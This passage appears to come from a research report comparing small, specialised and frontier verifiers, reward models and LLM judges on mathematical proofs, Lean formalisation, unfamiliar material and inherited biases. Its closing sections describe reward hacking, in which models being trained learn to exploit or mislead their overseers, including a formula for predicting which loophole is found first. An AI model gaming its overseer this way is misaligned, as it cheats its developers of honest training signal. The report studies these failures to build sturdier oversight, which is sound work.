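The 30-point gap between the two 7B models exaggerates the benefit of training, because the test set consists of cases that were hard for Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek judges. GPT-4.1 was not used to choose the cases, so it is a fairer comparison. The 3B verifier still beat it by four points overall and by ten in mathematics. The trained CompassVerifier models also led on a benchmark from a different group, Yan and colleagues, who published it in 2025 under the same name, VerifyBench. On its hard portion, they scored 87% to 90%, compared with 82% for DeepSeek-V3.

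Among other things, the verifiers learned grading conventions. The annotators wrote down why each disputed verdict was right or wrong, and the team found more than 30 recurring patterns. For example, an equivalent formula usually counts as correct, but not when the question asks for a simplified expression. Training on examples built around such mistakes, and on the same formula written in different ways, raised the 7B verifier's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

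A reference can help with proofs too, and it seems to make the size of the judge much less important. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges an olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, and compared their pass-or-fail verdicts with those of human graders on 200 proofs. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the graders 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The differences between the three models could be due to chance, but Claude cost $32.45 for the 200 proofs and GPT-OSS-120B cost 32 cents. None of these judges had special training. The frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters when a pass-or-fail verdict isn't enough.

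### Proofs without a reference

Small general judges do worse than large ones when no correct solution is available. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three collections of olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. All six were general models prompted to act as judges, so the study offers no evidence about specialised training.

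Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were also less consistent. Each judge graded each proof three times, and the share of proofs on which all three verdicts agreed was up to 25 points lower for the small models than for the frontier ones. The choice of prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led judges to reject many sound proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

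Nearly all of the small models' disadvantage came from passing flawed proofs. The paper calls this error a "false negative", because the judge failed to detect a flaw; this report calls it a false acceptance. The small models' false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher.

Naik and colleagues read the small models' explanations and found two common ways of missing an error. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed step in its own working and then approves it. One of their prompts lists a typical flawed step: if a and b have no common factor and a prime p divides a + b, then p divides b. This looks natural but is false for a = 2, b = 3 and p = 5. In the second, the judge notices a gap in the proof, fills it with its own argument, and gives the proof credit for that argument. A proof that covers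 only some of the cases can pass this way.

The team had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for better prompts to test whether the small models were unable to detect such errors or just weren't checking for them. It found 12 prompts that together led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 for the best single prompt. One of the 12 makes use of the judge's tendency to repair proofs silently by telling it to fix the proof, then fail it if any fix was needed. These prompts are too strict to use alone, since some of them cause the judge to reject more than a third of sound proofs.

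A second search therefore looked for a combination of prompts that would judge both kinds of proof well. The resulting combination uses 12 calls to the same model: five with one general grading prompt, and seven with prompts that check for different problems, such as misapplied theorems or missing cases. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. If the calls were independent, a flawed proof that half of them accepted on average would pass only 19% of the time, and a sound proof that 85% of them accepted on average would pass 98% of the time. Real calls are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so varying the prompts matters. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times gave worse results, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave almost no gain.

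With the 12 calls, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on ProofBench, one of the three collections, rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. It gave the same verdict all three times on 92% of proofs, up from 77%. The team concluded that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. That holds for balanced accuracy on olympiad problems, but the small models' main weakness, passing flawed proofs, remained. On the largest collection, GPT-OSS-120B still passed 14% of flawed proofs with the 12 calls, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 with one.

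### Checking every step

Older verifiers that score each step of a solution do badly on proofs, though they might be expected to do well because a single faulty step can invalidate a proof. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by three frontier models of the time to 80 recent olympiad problems, and paid mathematicians to mark all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct.

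When judging whole solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, and the small open model gpt-oss-20B reached 83.9%. Six trained step-scoring verifiers of 1.5B to 72B parameters scored between 52.5% and 66.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the six, a 72B model, had led open models on an easier benchmark, but Qwen3-8B, a general model a ninth of its size, beat it by 11 points with thinking enabled.

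There are two likely reasons. Developers often trained such verifiers to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is a different question from whether the step is justified. The verifiers also give their scores immediately, and longer reasoning helped a great deal. Moving gpt-oss-120B from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its step-level score (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right steps and on wrong ones) from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. A judge has to follow a proof from one step to the next, so combining many quick readings doesn't replace a careful one.

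The weaker judges in this test failed by marking nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single value. A 36B open model approved the step without mentioning the gap, which the human annotators had caught.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small verifier can gain from better training. The team trained Qwen3-4B to reason about a proof and then label each step. The labels came from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Claude models wrote each proof sentence by sentence in both English and Lean's language. The first sentence whose Lean version failed the check was labelled "incorrect", as was every sentence after it. Another model call removed cases where only the Lean syntax was at fault. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation.

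The first two columns below show balanced accuracy, and the third shows how often an overseer labelled every step of a proof correctly.

| Overseer | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | The team's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 37.1 | 53.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human step labels | 63.1 | 57.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, longer training on more data | 79.0 | 71.8 | 78.7 |
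| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 85.5 | 83.2 | 75.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 86.0 | 85.4 | 78.3 |

The first three rows hold size and thinking mode fixed, so they isolate the effect of training. Training helped a great deal, even allowing for unusable responses. These counted as errors and probably explain why the untrained model did worse than a coin toss on Hard2Verify. The human labels came from shorter problems with final answers, which may be why they helped less. Training the same model to solve problems helped it solve more of them but made it no better at checking proofs.

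The trained 4B verifier matched frontier models on only two of the team's five tests. One was the team's own benchmark, which was made with the same process and Claude models as the verifier's training data. The other was PRMBench, where every overseer found the first error in a solution less than half the time. On IMO-GradingBench, which Grayzel and Naik and colleagues also used, the frontier models stayed at least nine points ahead of even the longer-trained version. A larger verifier might not have closed the gap, since an 8B version did about as well as the 4B one. The main 4B verifier also gave only a small gain when it helped to choose one of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

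### University and research mathematics

On more advanced material, frontier models miss many flawed proofs too. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked 11 general models to judge 888 model-written proofs that mathematicians had annotated. Most of the proofs were at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 was the best at rejecting flawed proofs, but it still accepted 26% of them and rejected 22% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the sound proofs but also 62% of the flawed ones. These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because the team kept those on which a 35B model had given conflicting verdicts.

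Judges also rejected some flawed proofs without finding the real error. When Kong and colleagues required a judge to both reject the proof and identify the real error, the share of flawed proofs it caught fell by 12 points on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73% to 55%. Most benchmarks give a judge credit for rejecting a flawed proof because of an imaginary error, but its explanation would mislead anyone who tried to fix the proof.

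The same team trained a specialised verifier that beat the frontier judges. They trained the 35B model they had used for selection on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs. Most of the annotated proofs were flawed, which made the verifier reject too many proofs, so the team added 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired. The training reward depended on both the verifier's verdict and whether its explanation matched the expert's. In final use, the verifier reads each proof eight times and passes it only if it approves the proof every time. The table shows results on 94 proofs held out from training.

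| Overseer | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B model, prompted only | 76.1 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| 35B model, trained, one reading | 81.4 | 23.0 | 79.2 |
| 35B model, trained, eight readings | 79.4 | 15.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2 | 20.0 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 24.2 | 70.4 |

Training raised balanced accuracy by 15 points with model size held fixed, and the extra readings added three more. This is the best result for a specialised verifier on proofs, and a large lead over GPT-5.5. However, the result comes from only 94 proofs, and the verifier had probably seen other proofs of the same problems during training. It had also learned which errors the annotators counted as serious. GPT-5.5 had not, and on the full set nearly all of its wrong rejections came from treating minor omissions as fatal. The result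 is a good reason to train a verifier when experts can annotate a few thousand examples of exactly the work it will check, but it doesn't show that the verifier would beat GPT-5.5 on proofs from another source.

An alternative is to train only part of the checking process. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one set of model calls looks for possible errors and another decides whether each is real. The searching calls split the proof in two, then split each half again, and list objections to every part and to the whole. The checking calls then classify each objection as imaginary, minor or serious, and a single serious one is enough to reject the proof. The reasoning is that assessing a specific objection is easier than finding one. This held in the paper's tests, where the same model separated serious objections from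 harmless ones much better than it separated good proofs from bad ones.

The measure is the share of flawed proofs that the system could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of sound ones. All the figures below are for gpt-oss-120b, so model size is the same throughout.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
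| Separate search and checking | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Splitting the task helped in every test. Training the checker helped a lot on the Putnam problems, a little on research problems and not at all on Hard2Verify. The practical benefit is greatest when sound proofs are rare. If one proof in a hundred is sound, a mathematician working on research-level problems would read about 68 proofs for each sound one with the voting method, and about 40 with the trained checker. Results in real use would probably be somewhat worse, because the team chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs it used for scoring. Outside these tests, the system found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and it helped another AI system settle three open conjectures, whose proofs experts then confirmed.

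Judges that work without such a system remain unreliable at this level. For *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark built from lemmas (intermediate results) in recent research papers, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a general judge had accepted. They found that between 67% and 83% were correct, depending on which model had written them.

### Lean, the exact checker

Lean, the program behind the LeanPRM labels, is an extreme case of a specialised verifier. It has no learned parameters, and it checks only whether each step of a formal proof follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. It gives the same verdict every time, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that Lean makes judges of ordinary written proofs largely unnecessary. Once a proof is in Lean, the only thing left to judge is whether the formal theorem is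 the one people meant.

That remaining question is harder than it sounds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One is right. Another leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The third states only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean would accept a proof of the third version, but that proof would not show that the function reaches a maximum.

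Models make mistakes like these when they translate research automatically. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes files that Lean accepted even though they defined the central concept as "True", left out the theorem, or stated only one direction of an "if and only if" result. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 87.2% of one AI agent's translations of mathematical statements into Lean compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and kept the intended meaning. Across the systems tested, this gap ranged from 1 to nearly 30 percentage points.

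Lean's rejections are also hard to interpret, because a formal proof can fail even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Before filtering their data, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to review 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the Lean-based process had marked correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. Lean therefore very rarely accepts an incorrect written proof, provided that the translation is faithful, but it may reject many correct ones.

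Writing the formal proof also used to require an expert, but models can now do much of this work. Given about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, the Claude models in the LeanPRM project produced accepted proofs for more than a third, with one attempt at each and at most one syntax repair. Deciding whether a new formal statement means what its author intended still takes judgment, and general models often make that judgment. For example, the 57.7% figure in *Beyond Compilation* depends on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both had to rate a translation at least 9 out of 10 for it to count as faithful.

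## What happens when a specialised verifier meets material it was not trained on?

Specialised verifiers usually become less accurate on unfamiliar material, and they often do worse on it than general judges. The size of the drop depends on what is new. When only the supervised model has changed, the drop seems modest and retraining helps. A new subject or a new form of answer can reduce accuracy far more, though there are exceptions, and some apparent failures come from the way researchers posed the question.

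### The classifier argument

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that fine-tuning a language model to judge turns it into a classifier for one task, which sorts inputs into fixed categories and no longer follows new instructions. They ran each of four judges, trained by other teams and with 7B or 13B parameters, on all four teams' test sets. The first three columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels, and the last shows the correlation between the judge's grades and the labelled grades.

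| Overseer | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| Plain classifier, trained for each test | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

The judges' performance fell most when a test required a different kind of verdict from the one they were trained to give. Prometheus was trained to grade single responses and did badly at choosing between two, even when it graded both and the team compared the grades. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained on pairs and were poor at grading single responses. GPT-4 did reasonably well on everything, but it had also written the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which may have inflated its scores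 on them.

The plain classifier was DeBERTa, which can't write text and is about a twentieth of the size of the 7B judges. Huang and colleagues trained a copy on each judge's data, and it did about as well as the judge itself on three of the four tests. Many items in the fourth were probably too long for it. On the Prometheus test, its grades correlated at 0.95 or more with those of two 7B models trained on the same data, but at only 0.62 with GPT-4's. The 7B models' ability to write and reason added very little to their grading.

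Other tests supported the argument. When the team told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept giving verdicts in their usual format, without the reasoning. On pairs in which the wrong answer was better written, the four judges chose the right one 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. Auto-J fit the argument less well. Its accuracy at choosing the safer of two responses rose from 72% to 87% when the prompt asked about safety, so it had kept some ability to follow instructions.

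This is now an old study of weak models. Huang and colleagues compared the four judges with GPT-4, which differed from them in size as well as training, rather than with the same models before fine-tuning. The results therefore show that these judges lacked general ability, but not that fine-tuning had removed it.

The training method may matter too. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes image judges that were trained only to answer yes or no about one image at a time, then tested on choosing the better of two. A judge trained to imitate example verdicts struggled with the new task. A judge trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and leaves the model to find its own reasoning, adapted much better. Imitation may therefore cause much of the problem that Huang and colleagues described.

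These tests mostly changed the question put to the judge. The material can also change in its subject, in the form of the answers, or in the supervised model that produced them. The evidence is clearest for new supervised models, where researchers have changed one thing at a time. More tests cover new subjects, but they usually change something else as well. There is little evidence on new forms of answer.

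### New subjects

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) reached much the same conclusion as Huang and colleagues. It compared 37 general models with five specialised ones on 534 labelled items from eight data sets. In six of the data sets, the models had to judge whether a response contained something undesirable, such as instructions for a crime, personal information or statements that could damage a company's brand. The other two concerned factual accuracy and whether two statements meant the same thing. Four of the specialised models were safety filters (Llama Guard 3, Granite 3 Guardian and two sizes of ShieldGemma), and the fifth, Prometheus 2, was a judge that accepts custom criteria.

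All five had lower average F1 scores than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size to most of them, which was given a simple prompt. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad items caught. ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing. Llama Guard applied some of the new criteria but did badly on brand damage, which safety filters don't normally cover. Granite Guardian was the best of the five and beat Qwen in four of the six categories within its intended use. GPT-4o, the best general judge, scored 0.96.

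Biskupski and Kleber conclude that specialised models are unsuitable as general-purpose judges. This is probably right, but the comparison put those models at a disadvantage. Qwen2.5-7B was the only general model with 8B parameters or fewer to pass the study's earlier rounds, so the specialised models were compared with the best small general model. Qwen also wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while the filters returned only a label. Prometheus 2 had to give a yes-or-no verdict, often without a reference answer, and had not been trained to do either. The data sets had only 34 to 113 items each, and one person labelled them all. Granite Guardian's four wins out of six are therefore weak evidence that a filter is better within its speciality. The study provides stronger evidence about tasks like brand damage, where the filters had not been trained on the criterion.

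General judges also do worse on some subjects than others, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always come from specialised training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models of 0.6B to 14B parameters, none of them trained specifically to judge. Each model received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Each model made 64,824 of these decisions per setting, covering mathematics, science and general questions about everyday situations, pronouns and common misconceptions. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 agreed with an automatic answer checker 89.55% of the time, and the 3.8B Phi-4-mini did so 88.2% of the time.

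The drop from mathematics to general questions varied greatly by model family. With an answer limit of ten tokens, it was 9 to 11 points for Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models, but 37 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 95.9% to 58.7%. Laddha and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen2.5 was trained heavily on mathematics. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, since every judge had the reference answer.

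Some of the gap comes from the short answer limit. When Qwen2.5-7B could write up to 8,192 tokens, its average over all eight data sets rose from 77.5% to 86.6%. Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% on the pronoun questions. But longer reasoning made most of the judges slightly worse at mathematics, so the best setting can differ by subject.

The mathematics scores also overstate skill at judging, because most of the solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the solutions were correct 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 89%. Laddha and colleagues report plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects worse judgment.

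These results weaken the case that training alone explains failure on new subjects. A specialised verifier can fail because it never learned the new criterion, but a small model without specialised training can fail almost as badly because of its own limitations. Testing the same model before and after specialised training, on a subject the training left out, would separate the two causes.

### A small scorer that did transfer

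One small experiment made that comparison, and the specialised training helped. It built on the known finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving worse advice on unrelated subjects. A researcher fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B, one on 5,000 examples of insecure code and the other on 5,000 of secure code. The researcher also used about 1,800 leftover examples from the same data set to train two scorers, built from the smaller models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to return 100 for insecure code and 0 for secure code.

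The scorers, both trained only on code, then rated the two 12B models' answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy if it looks fresh. The answers differed subtly, often only in how they described a risk. The 2B scorer still gave the insecure-code model's answers higher misalignment scores on average, and it separated the two models better than a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In one example, Sonnet gave both answers a score of 15, while the 2B scorer gave them 47 and 12. Gemma 2 2B, which is the same size but lacked this training, could not tell the two models apart when prompted to do the same job, so the 2B scorer's ability came from the training.

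The scorer did less well on unfamiliar code than this suggests. On a separate set of coding tasks, it ranked the two models' responses correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for Sonnet. But it passed code that ran whatever text a user typed in. Sonnet caught this serious flaw, which never appeared in the scorer's training examples. The scorer also tolerated passwords written directly into the code, because some of the training examples labelled secure contained them.

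The scorer transferred from code to questions about food but not from one coding flaw to another, which is odd. It may have learned to recognise traces that this particular data set leaves in a model's writing. The scorers and the 12B models had trained on different examples from the same source. An earlier version of the scorer detected any fine-tuning, harmful or not, so the researcher added the secure-code model as a control. Adding medical advice to the training data made the scorer worse on the everyday questions.

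The effect was also small by the usual statistical standards, and the experiment covered only one supervised model and one cause of misalignment. A newer general judge than Sonnet 4.5 might also have detected the difference. Still, the result shows that a small specialised model can sometimes work outside its subject. Such a scorer could be a useful extra check, since it might cost as little as 1/3,000 as much as Sonnet. But the result gives no reason to expect the same scorer to detect misalignment with a different cause.

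### New forms of answer

A verifier can fail on a familiar subject when the answers take an unfamiliar form. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports how well different overseers check answers that are whole mathematical objects, such as equations, rather than numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two trained verifiers had agreement rates below 90%, mostly because they rejected too many correct answers. One was CompassVerifier, from the family of verifiers that beat GPT-4.1 on its developers' own test set. The general model Qwen3-4B reached 92.3% with no special training, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.2%.

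The subject was still mathematics and the task still comparison with a reference answer, so the most likely cause of the verifiers' failure is the form of the answers. Size can't explain it, because the small general model succeeded. The type of error also matters for training, because a verifier that rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form withholds the reward from good work, and the model it supervises could learn to avoid that form.

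An unusual prompt can make a verifier look far less capable than it is. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested scalar reward models on pairs of short descriptions, one of a morally acceptable action and one of an unacceptable action. When each description was scored as a response to the same fixed question, one 70B reward model preferred the acceptable action only 39.4% of the time, worse than chance. When the prompt stated what kind of action to describe, the same model was right 99.6% of the time. All five reward models studied closely scored at least 95.9% with the clearer prompt.

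A reward model scores how well a response answers its prompt. The original prompt hadn't asked for a moral action, so the earlier result wrongly suggested that the 70B model couldn't judge everyday morality. Some published failures on new subjects may have the same cause, particularly those of reward models, which receive no separate instructions about what to look for.

General judges can also rank differently when they have to give a different kind of verdict. Of the 16 models Laddha and colleagues tested, Phi-4 was the best at deciding whether an answer was correct but came ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57.

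### New supervised models

Developers replace their models every few months, so a verifier trained on one model's answers soon has to judge another's. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the verifier's performance. They collected answers to competition-style mathematics problems from four weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five stronger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges with 8B and 24B parameters to choose the correct answer from pairs in which both answers came from the same model.

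Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Part of that drop may occur because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. To isolate the effect of the training data, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers and tested both kinds of judge on the same strong answers. The newly trained judges did better in every case. When judges learned from pairs of good and bad judgments, the gain was 7.6 points for the 24B judge and 4.3 points for an 8B judge from the same developer. The gains were smaller with imitation training.

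For two of the three judge models, training the old judge further on new answers worked almost as well as training a new one from scratch. The newly trained judges also did as well, or nearly as well, as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, so a developer usually doesn't need to keep an old judge for old material.

Nearly all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on, even though the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The 24B judge's accuracy fell the most. The judges may have memorised some of the correct answers during training and only had to look for them. If so, test results on familiar questions overstate how accurately a judge can assess new ones.

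Changing the supervised model can affect a verifier very differently from changing the task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would succeed at a task from the agent's actions and their results. For each new task, the network receives a few labelled attempts, typically four successes and four failures, and checks which group a new attempt resembles more. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

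The network averaged 0.86 on attempts by the agent model whose attempts it was trained on, and 0.80 on attempts by a different model. Training on attempts by two other models instead of one raised the second average to 0.84, which recovered most of the loss. The network did not transfer to benchmarks that were missing from its training data, and a few labelled examples weren't enough for it to handle a new kind of work.

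The supervised models in these experiments weren't far more capable than the ones they replaced. The best of Singh and colleagues' stronger models still failed half the problems. The results support retraining verifiers regularly as models improve, but they give little evidence of how a verifier would perform on a model far more capable than those it was trained on.

### What a verifier inherits

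A specialised verifier starts as a general model and keeps some of that model's tendencies where its own training data offers little guidance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". On average, 2.3 of the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words were about achievement and choice, compared with none for the Gemma-based models.

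The team then trained its own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same data and settings for both to isolate the effect of the parent model. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Training on about 100,000 pairs from another collection largely closed that gap, but a gap remained between both families and reward models built on Qwen. Another group's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that group's training method preserved more of the parent model.

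The original Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities, so a general judge built on either would probably share this weakness. One-word replies are also an extreme test, and it is unclear how much the difference matters when a reward model scores a long answer.

Preference data can also correct one bias and leave a similar one in place. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models on pairs of sentences that continued the same text, one with a stereotype and the other with its opposite. Skywork's older 8B verifier, the one from the apples problem, preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype in 60% of the pairs about religion and 57% about race, but in only 42% about occupations and 36% about gender. Its overall figure was 49%, which would look neutral on its own. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly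 favoured gender stereotypes and none clearly favoured the opposite.

A model can avoid stereotypes so indiscriminately that it favours irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes the most of the five models, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the share fell to 13%.

A high benchmark score only partly protects against failures on unfamiliar material. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. Even for race and religion, the parent model's family predicted the result better than the benchmark score. A developer who builds the same verifier on a different parent model therefore has to repeat the stereotype tests, even if the training data and benchmark score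 stay the same.

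## Which overseer holds up when a model is trained against it?

No kind of overseer has held up in every experiment. Within a model family, larger overseers usually last longer before the supervised model learns to exploit them. In the most careful comparison, small verifiers that had learned from a much larger judge how to reason seemed to last longest, but the supervised models had learned to mislead that judge too, so their high scores meant little. Specialised training without such reasoning has helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

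### Why accuracy on fixed examples can mislead

A benchmark tests an overseer on a fixed set of outputs, but during training the supervised model's outputs shift toward those the overseer rates highly, including bad ones it overrates. Suppose an overseer overrates a kind of bad output that turns up once in 5,000 responses. This flaw hardly affects its benchmark score. But a training run draws tens of thousands of responses or more, so the model will probably produce that kind of output by chance, be rewarded for it, and then produce it more often.

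Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which flaw the search will find first. They call it exposure:

exposure = N × p × false acceptance rate

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting model's responses that follow a bad pattern, and the false acceptance rate is the share of those responses that the overseer accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time produces about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 0.3% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time produces about 0.7, even though the overseer is worse at catching it.

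The team tested this by training a 1.5B model on mathematics problems against seven overseers that compared its answers with a reference answer. The model almost never wrote worthless answers on its own, so the team first taught it to produce several patterns of worthless answer at low rates. It learned to exploit the overseer in 12 of the 36 main runs, all on hard problems. The model rarely solved these problems, so a worthless answer that passed was often the only rewarded response in its group of eight, and training reinforced it strongly. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which was also the pattern with the highest false acceptance rate in only six.

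A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would hold up in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5B model to check answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match. Fine-tuning raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that were accepted from 49% to 62%. But when the team trained a 7B model with each version as overseer, the model exploited only the fine-tuned version. The model trained with the original averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks at its best point, compared with 55.6 with the fine-tuned version and 55.0 with the rule-based checker alone.

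Lyu and colleagues ran both versions again, along with two other small overseers, three times each on hard problems.

| Overseer | Type | Runs in which the model exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' verifier, 1.5B | Specialised, reasons first | 3 of 3 |
| The model it was built from, 1.5B | General, reasons first | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | General mathematics model | 3 of 3 |
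| xVerify, 0.5B | Specialised, verdict only | 0 of 3 |

The fine-tuned verifier was 97.9% accurate on the supervised model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. The two are the same size and both reason, so the difference in the first two rows comes from the specialised training, though three runs each is a small sample. The xVerify result shows that specialised training doesn't have to make an overseer fragile. Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers that write out reasoning were easy to fool, with or without specialised training, while those that return only a verdict were much harder.

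Overall agreement with reference scores can mislead even when people use an overseer only to choose among responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But picking the response it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27.

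### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6B reward model as the gold judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a 1.2B model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold judge scored the results.

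One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter reward model chose among 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. When it chose among 100, it picked a response about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold judge scored the tornado response at −0.34. With 30,000 responses, the small model's pick was good again. Results for a single prompt are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

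The team fitted one formula for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

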